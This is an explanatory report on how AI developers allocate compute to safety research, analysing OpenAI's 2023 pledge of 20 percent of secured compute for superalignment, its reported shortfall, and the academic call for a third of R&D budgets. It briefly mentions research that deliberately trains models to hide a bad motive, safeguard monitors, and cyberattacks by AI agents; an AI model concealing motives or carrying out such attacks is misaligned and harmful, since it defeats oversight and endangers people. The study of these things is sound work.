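# Compute for safety research: what AI developers have promised, what they spend, and how it could be checked

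## How an AI company divides its compute

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Compute for safety research is the part a developer uses to make its models less likely to cause harm. Developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have a limited supply, and a chip being used to train a stronger model can't also be used to serve customers or test a model for dangerous behaviour. How much should go to safety became a public question in 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured. Leading academics have also called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

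### Counting compute

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but also Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so a job that runs on 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power and spending, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. By this measure, a GB200, from a later Nvidia generation, equals 2.53 H100s. In surveys from August 2025 that Epoch AI cites, an hour on an H100 cost about $1.30 on a long rental and an hour on a GB200 about $3.30, so the price per unit of computing was nearly the same.

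A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can still be short of them. Greg Brockman told taekim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI has been short of compute for many years, that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much they have, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets it. The outside market can only partly relieve the shortage. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which says OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better chips and software make each unit of computing cheaper,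 but according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

### What the chips do

Capability research improves what models can do. It includes the large training runs that produce new models and the experiments that come before them. For example, a team might train twenty small models on different mixtures of text and code to find out which mixture to use in the large run.

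Safety research uses the same machines, and often the same methods, as a company's other AI work. In a typical project, researchers deliberately train a model to hide a bad motive, then test ways of detecting the motive from the model's internal activity. Other projects test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Inference means running a trained model. External inference serves paying customers and other outside users, such as a law firm that has Claude summarise a contract, and it competes directly with research for compute. In a video covered by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman complained that demand for products such as image generation made it hard for OpenAI to launch new features and invest in research.

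Internal inference is a developer's use of its own models, such as when an engineer has a coding agent write and debug an experiment overnight. It was minor a few years ago but is growing fast. By October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Safeguards on running models also take compute. A developer may have a small second model read everything customers send and block requests for help with a weapon. The compute needed grows with traffic, since every request needs a check.

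Some of a company's chips are idle at any given time. They may be in a warehouse until a data centre has power and cabling for them, or waiting while engineers repair a failed machine in a large training run. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running one and a half to six months after it is sold, and estimates that about 69 percent of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running.

The categories partly overlap. When a safety researcher has fifty AI agents work on an experiment, the compute they use counts as both internal inference and safety research, and an accountant could record it under either.

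### Budgets, requests and contracts

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI divided its compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter, and that teams could file "flex" requests for more between budgets. A flex request is easy to grant when chips are idle. Otherwise, another team has to give up some of its compute, or the company has to rent more at short notice.

Renting compute at short notice is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, according to its share prospectus, amended in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about half of the quarter's compute bill. The company says in the prospectus that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*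 (Nolan, 2026) connects this difference to the company's wish to lock in capacity far ahead. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It named short-term compute as a main cause, together with $2.0 billion of charges for a donation scheme.

Developers get most of their compute through long contracts signed well before the chips run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) found $417 billion of such deals in the first version of Anthropic's prospectus, starting in 2026 or 2027 and lasting from one to twenty years, and a further $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The amended version raised total commitments, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, to about $895 billion. Anthropic is relying on future income to meet these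 commitments. When it announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, its revenue was running below $9 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). The customers expected to provide that income can leave at any time, a concern raised in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

The compute a developer has available next quarter depends largely on contracts signed a year or more ago, so a larger allocation for safety has to come mostly out of some other use. Secured compute, which is what a developer owns or has under contract, can therefore be far larger than what its researchers can use today.

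Within the budget, software decides which job runs where. Anthropic has built what its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud companies. A safety team in such a system probably has a quota or a place in a queue rather than its own machines. Managers can change that quota or place without moving any hardware.

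### How much there is, and where it goes

The figures in the table are Epoch AI's, except the one for Anthropic's 2026 spending, which comes from the investment research firm Sacra. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent credible intervals, meaning that Epoch AI estimates a 90 percent chance that each range contains the true value.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power, end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts (own disclosure) | about 1.4 gigawatts (OpenAI's estimate of its rival) |
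| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Spending on cloud compute, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Spending on compute, 2026 | about $50 billion expected for the year | $18.8 billion in the first nine months |
| Growth in compute spending | about 3 times a year | about 4 times a year |

One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100-equivalents. Running for a full year, these would supply about 150 million GPU-hours, worth around $200 million at $1.30 per GPU-hour. Companies' compute totals go out of date quickly. OpenAI's data-centre power was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023.

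Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power. Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet by these estimates it ended the year with about 68 percent as much computing power. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth that came late in the year. Even within one company, a team's share of spending can differ from its share of chip-hours if it works on old chips under a cheap contract while another team uses new ones rented by the month.

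How AI companies divide compute between research and serving customers is known only roughly. OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending, some $8 billion, into research and development, which Epoch AI converts to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which would be around 60 percent of its cloud bill that year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates from the prospectus that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 again went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. These splits count capability and safety work together as research, so they don't show how much compute goes to safety.

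### Directing compute and limiting it

Much writing on AI policy is about limiting compute, for example through government restrictions on chip exports or special rules for training runs above a certain size. A safety share instead sets how a developer divides its compute, without limiting the total. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 5 to safety, then triples its total and raises the safety share to 20 percent. Safety now gets 60 units, twelve times as much as before, and everything else gets 240, up from 95. This may satisfy someone who wants safety research to have better tools, but it does nothing for someone who wants capability research to slow down. A cap on total compute, in turn, could leave safety research with none.

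### The three parts of a share

A safety share has no definite meaning until whoever states it specifies which compute counts as safety, what total that compute is divided by, and what period both amounts cover.

The choice of denominator can distort safety-compute shares the most. Suppose a developer of OpenAI's size had a hypothetical 50,000 H100-equivalents on safety research at the end of 2025. Using Epoch AI's totals, that would be 2.9 percent of all its compute, 5.6 percent of its research compute, or 50 percent of the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Developers quote shares of all these kinds of total, so OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's more recent 6 percent are of little use for judging which company does more until both are measured against the same base.

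Even a developer's total compute is hard to define. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers on their own sites, and Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this capacity could change a developer's total by around 10 to 25 percent. Anthropic pays for such compute, while OpenAI historically did not. There is a decent case for leaving it out when calculating the share of compute that goes to safety, because a developer may be unable to move those chips to research. The problem is worse at Google DeepMind, which gets its compute from a parent company that also needs chips for advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's total at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 million to 2.6 million H100-equivalents, so the same safety programme's share could be about two and a half times as large at the low end of the range as at the high end.

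Deciding which compute to count in the numerator requires judgement. Safeguards on running models protect people, but they are also a cost of selling the product. If half of the imaginary developer's chips served customers and safeguards used 2 percent of that compute, counting them would add about 17,000 H100-equivalents to the safety programme and make it look a third larger with no new research. Teaching a model to follow instructions is harder to classify, since it makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

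Safety's share of compute depends on the period measured, because compute use comes in bursts. In a quarter with a huge training run, the share will be small even if the safety team's allocation has not changed. A promise that covers several years gives the developer more choice over timing. A developer that promises safety research 20,000 chip-years over four years could run 5,000 chips from the first day, or run none for three years and 20,000 in the last. Both plans would keep the promise, but under the second the research would arrive after the developer had released three years of new models to customers.

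## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI made its pledge on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new research team called Superalignment. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team's task was to solve it for superintelligence, meaning future AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, who had been leading the company's alignment work. They gave themselves four years and planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale, so they needed compute as well as staff.

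### The wording

OpenAI made the pledge in a single sentence of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence.

The words "secured to date" fix the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so anything the company bought or rented later doesn't add to it. Many people thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, which would have been a far larger commitment because the amount would have grown with the company. The South China Morning Post reported in its headline that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Leike also left out the qualifier when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", a remark quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

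OpenAI did not say whether "secured" included chips under contract that would arrive later. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), recalls that the company relied on a single compute provider three years earlier. The provider was Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If OpenAI's deals with Microsoft already entitled it to machines due in 2024 or 2025, a fifth of its secured compute was more than a fifth of the compute it was running. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it had secured in total.

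The period of four years gives the pledge an end date in July 2027, but OpenAI set no schedule within it.

The sentence also commits the compute to a problem, aligning superintelligence, rather than to a team. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to deploying them. Compute that another team used to work on the problem would therefore count. Readers could easily have missed this, because OpenAI wrote in the announcement's opening paragraph that it was starting a new team and dedicating the 20 percent "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team.

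Further down, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce risks such as misuse and disinformation. This passage is about work rather than compute, and OpenAI did not explicitly exclude compute for ChatGPT's safety from the 20 percent. But it would be strange to describe the new team's work as additional and then count compute for the existing work toward the 20 percent promised for the new work.

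### What a fifth comes to

The team never had a clear metric for calculating its share, according to a source familiar with the team cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

The first two readings differ by a factor of four because compute can mean either machines or an amount of calculation. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips. A fifth of the machines is 20 chips, which would provide 80 chip-years over four years. If OpenAI counted what its 100 chips could do in one year, a fifth of that is 20 chip-years, or 5 chips running for four years. The late-loaded version also provides 20 chip-years, but nearly all of them come at the end.

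As OpenAI grows, each of these amounts becomes a smaller share of its total compute. Suppose its compute is 1 unit in the first year and triples every year. The four years are then 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, which add up to 40. Using 20 percent of the first year's level every year takes 0.8 of the 40 units, or 2 percent. Using 5 percent takes 0.2 units, or 0.5 percent. The table gives the share of each year's compute that safety would get under each reading. The late-loaded figures are based on an assumed 1 percent of the first year's level in each of the first three years and 17 percent in the last.

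| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of each year's own compute (the popular reading) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 percent of the first year's level, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 percent of the first year's level, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

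The tripling is an assumption based on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at three times a year. The company's data-centre power has grown at about the same rate, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for the end of 2026. Each of these dates falls near the middle of one of the four pledge years, so the four figures add up to about 8 gigawatt-years over the pledge. A fifth of the original 0.2 gigawatts, kept up for four years, is 0.16 gigawatt-years, which is again 2 percent of the total.

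The shares are smaller when measured in computing power instead of electricity, because newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. At that rate, the four-year total is 85 times the first year's computing power, and the shares fall to 0.9 and 0.2 percent. If OpenAI had only doubled its computing power each year, they would be 5.3 and 1.3 percent. If contracts for future chips doubled the base, every share in the table's last three rows would double.

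A fifth of 103,000 H100-equivalents is about 20,600, though OpenAI was probably running somewhat fewer chips in July 2023 than in December. Over four years, 20,600 H100-equivalents would supply about 720 million GPU-hours. At $1.30 an hour, those would cost about $940 million, or roughly one week of OpenAI's expected compute spending in 2026. If the pledge is read as 5 percent, the four-year total falls to about 180 million GPU-hours, or $235 million.

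Leike was right when he said in the summer of 2023 that the pledge was not a small amount, because it was a fifth of the machines at a company that was short of them. The same 20,600 H100-equivalents were about 5 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled and Altman came back. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and he left the board. According to Kahn, he never returned to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Kahn's sources denied reports by some outlets that he was still leading the team remotely.

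In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The experiments were a small-scale stand-in for the team's problem of how people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves.

Leike resigned the same week Sutskever's departure became public, and he explained why in a series of posts on X. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that the research was getting harder to do.

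OpenAI confirmed that the separate team no longer existed. It said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn reported that OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. Kahn summarized their plan as putting much more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to making later, more powerful models safe.

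More people left over the summer. By August, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI were gone, according to a former researcher interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave a different date for the end of Superalignment. She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in May 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and disband Superalignment, The Mendocino Voice reported. The reports from May 2024 are better evidence of when Superalignment ended, since journalists wrote them that week and OpenAI confirmed the change. OpenAI later broke up its mission alignment team too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. But that team of seven existed to promote the company's mission, so we can learn little about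 compute from its closure.

Closing the Superalignment team did not in itself break the pledge, because OpenAI had promised the compute to a problem and researchers on other teams could still work on it. But the closure made the pledge harder to track from outside, since there was no longer a single group whose allocation could be compared with the 20 percent.

### How much compute the team received

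Leike's posts are the best evidence on the record because he ran the team, knew its budget first-hand, and wrote under his own name. But he gave no percentage, and in the posts that CNN and Kahn quote he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team whom OpenAI lists among the contributors to the announcement, said in a 2024 interview that the commitment had helped to recruit many people and that OpenAI broke it after the November crisis.

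Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got a far smaller, ordinary allocation in the quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions.

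OpenAI turned down the team's requests for more compute at a level well below the promised 20 percent, so the team's size does not excuse the shortfall. It is fair to doubt that about 25 people would have kept a fifth of OpenAI's chips busy from the first month, since that would have been more than 800 H100-equivalents each, using Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2023. But one source said the shortage stymied the team's more ambitious ideas.

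Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said that getting compute became harder after the fight over Altman in November 2023, which matches Leike's complaint about the last few months. They also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute, which suggests that the team lost its compute when it lost his support. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning, in which case OpenAI had probably never set the compute aside. On either account, the team had no reserved quota and had to compete with the rest of the company for chips.

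The six anonymous sources may have shared a grievance, and people close to one small team tend to hear the same stories, so their accounts may not be independent. But they had a good reason to stay anonymous. Some feared for their jobs, and OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. (Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision.) The story also named the executives involved, which made it specific enough to deny. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. When OpenAI defended itself that summer, it argued about what the promise covered, and the news reports of its defence contain no denial that it had refused the team's requests.

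In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on internal memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. According to a summary in the business newsletter Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team's share of compute was only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

Tech Brew does not specify what this is a percentage of. Its account of the pledge is also looser than the original, because it has OpenAI promising a fifth of its computing power to the team, with no mention of July 2023 or of four years. The base makes a real difference here:

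- If the figure is a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, the team had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents. That is at most two-fifths of what the 5 percent reading requires.
- If it is a share of what OpenAI had when the team closed, the amount was larger. After ten months of growth at a threefold yearly rate, OpenAI would have had about two and a half times its July 2023 compute, so 1 to 2 percent of the new total would be 2.5 to 5 percent of the old one. The top of that range just reaches the 5 percent reading.
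- If it is a share of the number of chips, the old hardware pulls it down. Where the team's chips were a third as fast as the company's average, 2 percent of the chips would be about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

No version comes near 20 percent, so the New Yorker's figure supports what Kahn's sources said. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because Kahn's source had offered that same schedule, 1 or 2 percent at the start and the bulk in the fourth year, as a possible meaning of the pledge. The detail about old hardware is also plausible, since Friar writes that OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines.

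### The promise restated

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to research on AI safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, to give the percentage it was actually dedicating.

The senators had cited both the announcement and Kahn's report, but their question left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. They also asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number.

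Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company continued to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV (2024) reported. As in the original pledge, his letter measured the 20 percent against the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured" by the previous July. But he maintained that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman made a similar statement on 1 August. He posted that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said a year earlier.

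OpenAI's argument about the team is reasonable, because its announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Kahn's sources described only one team's budget. Work elsewhere in the company on overseeing or testing much stronger models could fairly count toward the pledge, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute that work used.

The rest of the restatement is harder to reconcile with the original pledge. In 2023 OpenAI pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of ChatGPT as separate. A year later, the pledge seemed to cover any safety work. The restatement also replaced the four-year period with "multiple years" and gave no end date.

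With this change in scope, a company could get most of the way to the pledge by filtering its customers' requests, without running any experiments on aligning superintelligence. In the previous section's example, the safeguards on running models at a developer of OpenAI's size took about 17,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was 20,600 H100-equivalents, so those safeguards would account for more than four-fifths of the pledged amount.

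Altman's post could also be read as a much bigger promise than the first one. He probably didn't mean it that way, since he was referring back to the July 2023 pledge and Kwon's letter had just kept the original base for the 20 percent. But he did not mention compute already secured, and VentureBeat reported that he had committed at least 20 percent of OpenAI's compute resources to safety research. A fifth of everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would be about 349,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times as much as a fifth of the 2023 total. The two statements left the public with two very different ideas of what OpenAI had promised.

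Kwon also pointed the senators to a new safety and security committee that was reviewing the company's processes. It could have requested and checked the compute records, but Altman was one of its four leaders, so it was not independent of the person whose promise it would have been checking.

### Before July 2027

Friar has since published OpenAI's power figures for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which outsiders can use to estimate the company's 2023 stock of compute and how much its compute has grown. But OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how much went to the purpose of the pledge, or to have published a running total, a schedule or a list of the work it counts. In 2026 it disclosed how much extra compute it uses to monitor its models, but it gave the figure as a fraction of the compute being monitored, which can't be compared with a fifth of the 2023 stock.

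OpenAI was even vaguer with the New Yorker. Altman said that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. When the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Reducing the risk of such a disaster was OpenAI's stated reason for the pledge, though one spokesperson's answer is poor evidence of how the company uses its chips.

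The four years end on 5 July 2027, and OpenAI could still meet the weaker readings of the pledge. Even if it had used no compute for aligning superintelligence by December 2026, it could deliver the 180 million GPU-hours of the 5 percent reading in the remaining seven months by running about 35,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2 percent of what it had at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of what it has now. But suppose the pledge meant 20 percent every year. If the team's allocation in the first year was as small as the sources say, and other teams did not provide the rest, OpenAI has already missed that year and can't make up the shortfall later.

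Whether OpenAI has broken its pledge therefore depends on a schedule that it never wrote down. If it had planned to supply the compute late, it would probably have told Sutskever and Leike when the chips would come, because they were recruiting researchers and planning experiments around the promise. Kahn's source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent, which makes such a plan unlikely. More likely, OpenAI announced a round number before anyone had turned it into a budget, and the team then lost out to products and other research when chips were short. The team almost certainly got far less compute than an ordinary reader of the announcement, or a new recruit, would have expected, but it is much harder to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as literally worded.

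On 6 July 2027, after the four-year period has ended, an outsider would still need to know three things to judge whether OpenAI had kept the pledge: how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how many GPU-hours it had used for the pledge since then, and which projects it had counted. This information is in OpenAI's own records, which the pledge did not oblige the company to publish.

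## The academic call for a third of AI research budgets

Less than four months after OpenAI's pledge, a group of academics proposed a larger share for the whole industry. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major tech companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. It was released as a preprint on 24 October 2023, a week before an international AI Safety Summit in the UK. Its authors included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2023). The Turing winners were Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao.

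### Three versions of the call

In May 2024, *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. It kept the fraction and addressed the same companies and funders, but was more specific about what the money was for.

A third version came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of scientists from China and the West near Oxford in October 2023. A week after the preprint appeared, the Center for Human-Compatible AI published their statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

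| Version | Who should spend | How much | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, October 2023 | Major tech companies and public funders | At least a third of their AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |
| Dialogues statement, October 2023 | Leading AI developers | A "minimum spending commitment" of a third of their AI R&D | AI safety |
| Dialogues statement, October 2023 | Government agencies | "At least the same proportion" | Academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance |
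| *Science* article, May 2024 | Major tech companies and public funders | At least a third of their AI R&D budget | Nine listed research problems, and safety and ethical use |

The Dialogues statement calls for a commitment from developers and leaves out ethical use. The Chinese version is narrower still, because it calls for a third of R&D funds to go to safety research, while the English version has only "AI safety". Neither version specifies the total that the government's proportion applies to. Six people, including Bengio and Yao, signed both the statement and the preprint, so the two calls for a third are not independent.

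The preprint lists five research problems and the *Science* article lists nine. The additions include resilience, which covers tools to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. The *Science* article also suggests that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

Both papers describe a third as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. If the other two-thirds went to capabilities, safety would get half as much. According to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would give safety half the budget.

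### The argument

The paper argues that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, that safety is a small part of current research, and that the open problems in safety are hard and won't be solved without deliberate work. It concludes that companies and funders should spend an amount on safety comparable to what they spend on capabilities.

Bengio and colleagues warn that more capable systems have larger effects, and that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own. When they wrote, investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, and tech companies had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how the extreme risks would arise. By October 2026, a series of cyberattacks by AI agents had set off months of public debate, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung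 in UK* (2026).

Growing risk is a good reason for safety spending to grow, but a company that triples its budget and keeps the safety share the same has already tripled its safety spending. A larger share is justified only if risk is growing faster than budgets or the share was too small to begin with.

The claim that the problems are hard has decent support. More capable models are better at producing false answers that convince the people checking them, and larger models are harder to interpret. The paper accepts that some kinds of robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, improve as models grow. It also says that some problems may need breakthroughs and that it is unclear whether technical work can solve them in time.

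This is a strong argument for starting early but a weaker one for spending a lot, because ten times the money may not produce a missing idea. The paper's answer is that few people had worked on many of the problems, so more research could still make progress. It also argues that, unlike advances in capabilities, solutions to the safety problems won't come just from using more computing power to train bigger models. Its argument for spending a third of research budgets on safety therefore doesn't extend to giving safety a third of the chips.

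The paper argues for "comparable" rather than just "more" spending on the grounds that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, so it is better to spend too much than too little. If that is right, it supports a high share, but it would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third.

The Dialogues participants also called AI safety a global public good, which is probably the best argument for a common minimum. A company that develops a better safety method pays for the work, while rivals and the public get much of the benefit, so companies will tend to spend less on it than society would want. A company that moved a third of its budget to safety might fall behind if it acted alone, but its relative position would change much less if all its rivals did the same.

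A fixed share of the budget also grows as the budget does, unlike OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its 2023 compute. But it doesn't depend on how dangerous a company's work is. A firm whose AI research is mostly about warehouse robots would be asked to spend the same share on safety as one training the most powerful models. The paper separately proposes "if-then" commitments, under which a company takes specific safety measures once its models reach specific dangerous capabilities. These would adjust to differences in risk better.

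### How small safety research is

In the preprint, the authors wrote that humanity spends "far less" on safety than on making AI more powerful, but gave no figure. In *Science* they added an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, citing two sources from Georgetown University.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, covers only robustness, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and reward learning (ways for a model to learn what people want). CSET did not present these as the whole of AI safety. The other source is a database from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which uses a model trained on human judgements to identify safety articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 of them from 2018 to 2023. The number published each year roughly quadrupled in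 that time, but safety was still only about 2 percent of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

More recent data give safety a slightly higher share, a little under 3 percent. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same years, roughly 10 percent of AI research, so the whole field produced about 2 million.

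Safety research has grown much faster at the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three top machine learning conferences since 2019. The safety share was 1.5 percent in 2023, when the academics made their call, and 8.3 percent in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. The rise is not due to a looser definition of safety than ETO's, because this count puts fairness and ethics in a separate category, whereas ETO includes undesired bias.

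The share is higher still among papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, about 12 percent of a set of 9,439.

All these shares are well below a third, but they measure papers, and the academics were asking for a share of budgets. ETO's total for AI research also includes work that does nothing to make the leading models more powerful, such as articles on reading X-rays. The figure of 2 or 3 percent therefore understates how much safety research there is relative to capability research.

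For companies, by contrast, publication counts probably overstate the share of research that goes to safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used titles to classify 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The safety share appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But readers pointed out that Finke had not searched a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. They also pointed out that the companies rarely publish research that makes their leading models more capable, which raises safety's share of what they do publish.

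The number of papers also doesn't measure the resources used for the research. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 relevant papers from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. One paper may have required a few weeks of a researcher's time, and another may have required a large cluster of chips.

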